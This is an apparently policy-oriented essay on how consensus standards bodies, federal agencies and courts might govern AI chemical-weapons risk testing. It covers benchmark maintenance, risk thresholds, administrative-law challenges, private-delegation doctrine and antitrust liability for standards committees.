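Under ANSI's continuous maintenance, a standard is open to changes at any time, and the developer doesn't have to give notice at the start of each revision. The developer still has to hold a public comment period, take a vote and answer objections. If the committee is quick, a change to a few questions might take four months instead of two years.

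Under continuous maintenance, people lose the early warning that a scheduled revision gives, and they have to keep watching for changes. A toxicologist who can spare two weeks every five years can review a new edition thoroughly, but she can't read a set of changes every month. A laboratory can pay someone to do that. Continuous maintenance therefore keeps all the formal rights of participation but makes them harder to use. Paying outside experts for their time would help, as would grouping the changes into two or three batches a year.

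ISO and IEC are less flexible with ordinary standards. They allow two separate amendments before a committee must publish a new edition, and they don't use corrections to replace information that is merely outdated. For documents that need frequent changes, a committee can ask for a "maintenance agency", a small group that updates part of the standard under rules that a central board approves.

The most promising arrangement for AI seems to be a stable method with a separate list of tests. The standard would set out what a chemical-weapons test must cover, how many attempts to make, how graders work and how to report the result. A smaller group would decide which benchmarks currently meet those conditions. The method might last five years, and each listed benchmark perhaps one.

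If approving a benchmark takes 4 months and each one stays useful for 14, it has about 10 useful months left once it is listed. The group would need to approve a new benchmark at least every 10 months to avoid a gap. Approving one every 7 months would give consecutive benchmarks a 3-month overlap.

The period when both tests are in use matters because a pass mark doesn't transfer from one test to another. Suppose a model gives 2 usable answers in 3,000 attempts on the old benchmark and 9 in 3,000 on the new one, because the new questions are better at eliciting them. The same model would meet a limit of one in a thousand on the old test and exceed it threefold on the new one. Running several models on both tests during the overlap would show how much harder the new one is to pass, but somebody would still have to decide whether to change the limit.

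The drawback is that most of the power moves to the people who choose the benchmarks on the list. A balanced committee could spend two years on an excellent method, and then three people could choose an easy benchmark in an afternoon. If those three took no comments and heard no appeals, the list wouldn't be a consensus standard, even if the method were one.

The standard could limit this by setting conditions for adding a test to the list. It might require evidence that independent graders usually agree and that the questions haven't leaked, and give each entry an automatic expiry date. The group could be allowed to remove a leaked test at once and hear objections afterwards, since a gap of a few weeks does less harm than a test that everyone can cheat on. Adding a test should take longer, with a short comment period and a written reply to anyone who objects.

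An agency could instead maintain its own list. Its choices would be easier to challenge in public, but the agency would need staff who understood the tests, and the fixed-edition rule would still apply to any list it incorporated by reference.

### Can a committee agree on acceptable risk?

Even a committee that worked quickly might not agree on how much risk is acceptable. Two toxicologists can both accept that a chatbot gives usable help once in 2,000 attempts and still disagree about whether its developer should release it. One may care more about rare disasters, and the other about the benefits to millions of users. Better measurements won't settle that disagreement, because it isn't about the measurements.

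On this view, a voluntary consensus standard is unlikely to contain a meaningful limit on catastrophic risk. A committee that tries to write one may get stuck or, perhaps more often, agree on wording that everyone can vote for because it leaves the question open. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum level of risk, and NIST's planned testing draft leaves the requirements to each organisation.

A committee can also reach consensus by overruling the people who disagree. ISO defines consensus as the absence of "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide which opposition counts as important. They must listen to objectors and try in good faith to resolve their concerns, but objectors can't veto the standard. If consumer groups held out against a limit of one in a thousand, the leaders could record their objection and carry on. This procedure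 is sensible for settling the width of a screw thread but poor for deciding how much danger the public should accept from a chatbot, since most of the people in danger don't take part.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compares three possible groups of countries for writing frontier safety standards. A small group of like-minded states would be quick but have little legitimacy, while a group as broad as SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, would have a lot of legitimacy but be slow. She assigns safety thresholds to the small group because they reflect the members' values and appetite for risk. These ratings are her judgement rather than measurements, but the reasoning is strong. The easiest way to get agreement on a threshold is to invite only people who already agree, and for a US agency that would conflict with the balance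 requirement.

This objection can go too far, since committees regularly write safety limits, and Congress made the limits in the ASTM toy standard law. Agreement on toys is easier because almost everybody wants to stop children choking, and injury records show whether a limit works. Chemical attacks carried out with a chatbot's help are too rare to provide similar records. People also disagree much more about how to weigh the benefits of AI against a small chance of mass death than about the right size for a toy's wheels.

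The usual reply is that standards should define how to measure and public authorities should set the threshold, as Circular A-119 already allows. That leaves the threshold to officials whom voters can remove, at least indirectly, and whose reasons a court can review.

Leaving the threshold to the agency works only if the committee doesn't build part of it into the measurement method. Suppose a model gives no usable answers in 2,995 attempts. Its true rate of usable answers is below about 0.077 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 0.154 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Against a limit of one in a thousand, the model passes at the first two levels and fails at the third, so a standard that prescribed 95 per cent would make part of the agency's decision for it.

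A better standard would make testers report all three figures. It could also require separate results for an attacker with no training and one with a chemistry degree, or for an hour of trying and a month. The agency could then choose which attacker worried it most. Testing would cost more, and no committee could list every choice that involves a value judgement. But the standard would make the largest ones public, so people who can't follow the chemistry could still have an opinion on them.

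The harder problem is that there may be no public authority to set the threshold. No federal agency has general power to limit the risk from AI models, and the June 2026 executive order left the cyber threshold to officials working in secret. If a standard provides a measurement but nobody sets a limit, customers and companies will probably use whatever number is already available, such as AILuminate's 0.1 per cent for its top grade. A private group would then have set the limit without public debate.

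Splitting the two tasks would also speed up the process, because people's views about acceptable risk change much more slowly than benchmarks do. If an agency wrote its limit as a level of harm, such as how much a chatbot may improve a novice's chance of making a chemical weapon, it wouldn't have to debate the limit again each time the test questions changed. Someone would still have to work out which score on the new test matched that limit, and the companies being tested would have strong views about the answer.

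## What legal risks come with relying on privately written rules?

A company that fails a required test has a reason to challenge in court how the test was written. Suppose an agency requires the chemical-weapons test and a small AI developer's model fails it. The developer then learns that five large laboratories held 11 of the 15 seats on the committee that wrote the test. The developer could sue the agency for relying on a biased committee or for letting private companies make law. It could also sue the laboratories, and perhaps the standards body, for using the committee against a competitor.

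### Can anyone sue under the NTTAA or the Circular?

Private parties probably cannot sue an agency directly under section 12(d) of the NTTAA. The section tells agencies which standards to use, but it gives nobody an express right to sue when they disobey. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that only Congress can create a private right to sue, and it found none in a provision directed at the agencies doing the regulating. Section 12(d) is also directed at agencies, and no reported decision appears to let a private party sue directly under it.

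OMB states in section 16 of Circular A-119 that the Circular "does not provide new grounds for judicial review" and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A person therefore couldn't sue just because an agency had skipped the factors in section 5a.

Trade law doesn't help much either. Under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Right of action*, generally nobody can sue over a breach of US trade obligations on standards. A foreign developer that thinks an agency wrongly ignored an international standard would have to persuade its own government to complain to the World Trade Organization.

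Judges have treated at least one similar law the same way. The Data Quality Act of 2000 required OMB to write guidelines on the quality of the information agencies publish, and people can ask agencies to correct errors. *Data Quality Act claim rejected by court* (Center for Effective Government, 2004) reports that a second court refused to review how an agency handled such a request, finding that the Act gave no express or implied right to sue. Because this is a different statute, the ruling only suggests how a judge might read the NTTAA.

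### How a flawed process reaches a court anyway

Legal challenges usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules and how people can challenge them. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that judges can check whether an agency stayed within its authority, made a reasonable and adequately explained decision, and followed the required procedures. A plaintiff doesn't need a separate right to sue under the NTTAA, because the APA lets people challenge final agency action that is "not in accordance with law". Section 16 of the Circular doesn't prevent such suits, since it only rules out new grounds for review.

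The developer could argue that the agency broke section 12(d) by passing over a practical consensus standard. Judges would decide for themselves what the section means, as the Supreme Court has required since *Loper Bright* (2024). The Act doesn't define a voluntary consensus standards body. The five attributes come from OMB, so judges could find them persuasive without being bound by them. But judges would probably give the agency wide discretion to decide that a standard was impractical.

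A challenge to the agency's reasons is more promising. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges have assessed agency decisions on the reasons the agency gave at the time, not on reasons its lawyers add later. If the preamble said only that the agency chose the chemical-weapons test because it was a voluntary consensus standard, the 11 seats could invalidate its whole justification. The seats would matter much less if the agency had also run the test on several models, checked whether graders agreed and answered the complaint about the committee. An agency may use a private standard that isn't a consensus standard, so it could then defend the test on its merits.

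Agencies must also respond to significant comments. For important rules, OMB encourages them to describe which standards bodies they consulted, whether federal officials took part and in what role, and how they worked with the technical committee. These descriptions give judges a record to review, but they also help opponents find weaknesses to challenge.

Rules that rely on secret tests are harder to defend in court. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit objected to a rule based on data that the public couldn't examine. In 2008 the same court faulted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for relying on staff studies that the agency had released only in part. An agency that set its pass mark using laboratories' unpublished results would run the same risk. Publishing the method and summary results would help, but a judge might still want to know what the unpublished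 results contained.

To bring these cases in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury of its own. The developer has one because the rule applies to it, but the toxicologist may not. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who objected to FDA's decisions on an abortion drug lacked standing to sue, partly because those decisions didn't require the doctors to do anything. An unfairly strict test is therefore likely to be challenged in court, while a uselessly easy one may not be. This makes the APA a poor remedy for the kind of capture that people worry about most with AI laboratories.

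A rule can also be challenged in court long after it is issued. The usual time limit is six years, but in *Corner Post* (2024) the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule injures the plaintiff. Unless Congress set a shorter deadline, a laboratory founded in 2035 could challenge a rule from 2027.

Of the five attributes, due process reduces this risk the most, because it produces a record of objections and the committee's replies. If a toxicologist told the committee that the test questions were too easy, the agency can read the reply and judge whether it was convincing. But even a complete record wouldn't make up for a test whose graders disagreed half the time.

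### How much power can private bodies hold?

The Constitution limits how much power the government can hand to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated.

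The agreements on hours needed support from companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal and from representatives of more than half the miners. That threshold is comparable to the two-thirds vote in ANSI's example, and a second interest group also had to agree. It still wasn't enough, because a private committee's consensus can't replace a decision by the government.

Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a new coal law. Private boards could only propose minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

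The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, concerned standards more directly. In 2008, Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write performance standards for passenger trains. Freight railways own most of the track, and one that delayed Amtrak's trains could face an investigation. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed on the standards, an arbitrator could decide the wording.

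The D.C. Circuit struck the scheme down in 2013 because it considered Amtrak a private company. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose and sent the case back. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the scheme again because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the outcome, and due process doesn't allow a self-interested company to regulate its competitors. In 2018, the court saved the standards by removing only the arbitration clause, which meant that nothing could take effect unless the agency agreed.

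The most recent authority is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for rural and poor customers, among others. A private nonprofit estimates the programme's costs and the companies' revenue, and the FCC uses these estimates to set the rate the companies pay. Opponents argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work.

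The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC had the final say. The nonprofit couldn't make policy and had to take unsettled questions to the FCC, and anyone it harmed could ask the FCC for a fresh review. It didn't matter how often the FCC changed the estimates, because they couldn't take effect without its approval, "regardless of how freely given".

The horseracing cases show where judges still disagree. In 2020, Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under FTC oversight. At first the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the law, so when people objected to a horseshoe rule, it replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules. According to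 FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts to consider the amended rule-writing system have upheld it.

Federal appeals courts disagree about enforcement by the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit on 11 June 2026 that the Authority could not investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches and levy fines without the FTC's approval. The Sixth Circuit had decided the opposite in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could control enforcement by writing rules about it. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the system in 2024, before *Consumers' Research*. Oklahoma and other states have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and the Authority's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) shows that it was still filing its response in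 late August.

### Three designs for an AI rule

An agency that adopts one fixed edition of the chemical-weapons test after public comment runs little constitutional risk. The committee proposes a text, as the coal boards proposed prices, and the agency decides whether to use all, part or none of it. Under *Consumers' Research*, the agency could accept every standard that a standards body sent it, though the APA would still require the agency to give a reason each time.

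The risk increases if the adopted standard lets a small private group choose which benchmarks count, because each change to the group's list would alter companies' legal duties. The agency could avoid this by approving each new benchmark itself.

Automatic adoption of future editions is the most doubtful of the three designs. Congress would have to authorize it, as it did for the toy standard, whose new editions become law unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects.

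The toy procedure requires less agency review than the one in *Consumers' Research*, which its defenders could cite. In that case, the rate was "deemed approved" if the FCC made no change within 14 days, but the FCC had already reviewed the estimates, set the rate and published it. A revised toy standard can take effect without any action by the commission. The commission can also reject a revision only if it doesn't improve safety, which resembles the narrow review that the Fifth Circuit rejected for horseracing. On the other hand, the commission can write stricter toy rules of its own, and no court appears to have struck the procedure down.

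For AI, Congress could let the agency reject an edition for any reason and require it to publish its approval before the edition binds anyone. A one-page notice might satisfy the constitutional test. None of the five attributes can replace that approval, although openness would help the agency's staff follow the draft and decide quickly.

Licensed private verifiers raise a question on which the Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree, which is whether an agency can review a private body's enforcement decisions only after they take effect. If a verifier's finding that a model is unsafe triggered a fine of $1 million a day, and the agency took 60 days to review the finding, the company would owe $60 million before any official had made a decision. The Sixth Circuit might accept this if the agency could control verifiers through its rules. The Fifth Circuit probably wouldn't, since it considered later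 review too late.

The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because officials would impose the fines and emergency orders. The Under Secretary could also revoke a verifier's licence. That matters because the Fifth Circuit contrasted the FTC with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can deregister the private body that polices stockbrokers, remove its directors and enforce its rules directly. A regulation that forced companies to carry out whatever a verifier recommended would be harder to defend. It would be safer to treat the verifier's report as evidence, let the company respond, and impose a fine only after an official had decided the matter afresh.

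The Circular's appeals requirement does little here, because it covers complaints about how a body wrote a standard, not findings against a company. The balance requirement helps with the separate objection that companies are regulating their competitors. In the horseracing case, the trial judge rejected that claim because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. Such an interest would be much easier to show if large laboratories held 11 of a committee's 15 seats.

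### When a standard harms a competitor

Antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and a company that wins a private lawsuit normally gets three times its losses. A standard is an agreement about what counts as an acceptable product, and the people who write it often sell competing products.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the abuse happened after the standard was finished. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the boiler code. He and the chair arranged for someone to ask ASME whether the code allowed a delay. The chair drafted an unfavourable answer, which ASME sent out on its letterhead, and the competitor's salespeople then told customers that Hydrolevel's device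 didn't meet the code.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. ASME had given volunteers the appearance of authority to speak for it, and the Court thought liability would encourage standards bodies to supervise their volunteers.

A balanced committee would not have prevented this, because no consensus vote was involved. An AI test will need many such interpretations. For example, a start-up might ask whether it can run the chemical-weapons questions through a cheaper automated grader. If an engineer from a competing laboratory answers alone, the standards body could face the same liability. The due process attribute helps if the body also applies it to interpretations, by publishing each question and having several people with no stake in the answer approve it. But OMB wrote the requirement for the development of standards and doesn't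 say whether it covers interpretations.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code. The association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people, including sales agents and one sales director's wife, to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against the change. The steel makers won 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as asked, they would have lost 390 to 164 without those votes.

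A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and partly believed that plastic pipes were unsafe, but had still subverted the association's process. It awarded $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. Allied argued that because many states and cities adopt the code, it was lobbying governments, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court rejected that defence for the harm that the private standard itself caused in the market.

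The abuse was possible here because anyone could pay to join and vote, without any balance among interests. ANSI's limits on interest categories would make the same tactic much harder if the standards body classified recruits by who was paying them. A laboratory could still distort the vote by persuading independent members with misleading test results.

### What the 2004 Act covers

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages if their procedures have the five attributes, in a manner consistent with the 1998 version of Circular A-119. The same attributes qualify a standard for the federal preference.

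The Act gives standards bodies only partial protection. Judges must weigh a body's standards work under the "rule of reason", which compares its benefits and harms to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work also owes only actual damages for conduct the notice covers. The Act doesn't protect price-fixing or dividing up markets, and its definition of a standards body excludes the people and companies that take part.

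Suppose that an unfair chemical-weapons test costs a start-up $20 million in lost sales, and that a court finds everyone involved liable. Leaving out interest and legal costs, the most that the start-up could win from each defendant would be:

| Defendant | Does the 2004 Act limit damages? | Maximum damages |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body with the five attributes, which gave notice | Yes | $20 million |
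| The same body without the notice | No | $60 million |
| Laboratory with a seat on the committee | No | $60 million |
| Forum of laboratories without the five attributes | No | $60 million |

The start-up couldn't collect the full amount from each, because courts subtract what other defendants have paid.

### A forum of competing laboratories

A forum that only frontier developers can join lacks openness and balance, so the 2004 Act wouldn't protect it or its members. Falling outside the Act doesn't make the forum's work illegal. Judges usually apply the rule of reason to product standards even without the Act, and a report describing how members test for chemical-weapons risks is unlikely to restrain competition.

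The risk increases if members agree to act on the results, such as by not releasing any model that fails a shared test or by no longer selling computing services to developers that refuse to run it. A smaller company could argue that the forum chose a test only large laboratories could afford. Members could also create legal risk by sharing release dates or prices while discussing safety.

The laboratories couldn't defend such an agreement just by arguing that competition in AI is dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The laboratories would have a stronger defense if they showed that a shared test gives customers reliable information and lets more developers compete on safety.

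Members can reduce the antitrust risk in other ways. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for companies that notify the government of joint research. It might cover work on measuring a model's chemistry knowledge, but probably not an agreement on when to release the model. Members can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. They are generally free to ask an agency to adopt their test, because antitrust law protects genuine lobbying of the government.

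Taking the test to an open and balanced standards body would help more. Outsiders could object to a requirement that only the large laboratories could meet, and the laboratories could no longer approve it by themselves. Each laboratory would still be liable for three times the damage caused by its own conduct on the committee. Its engineers would need to keep records of why they supported a strict requirement, especially one their own model already met.
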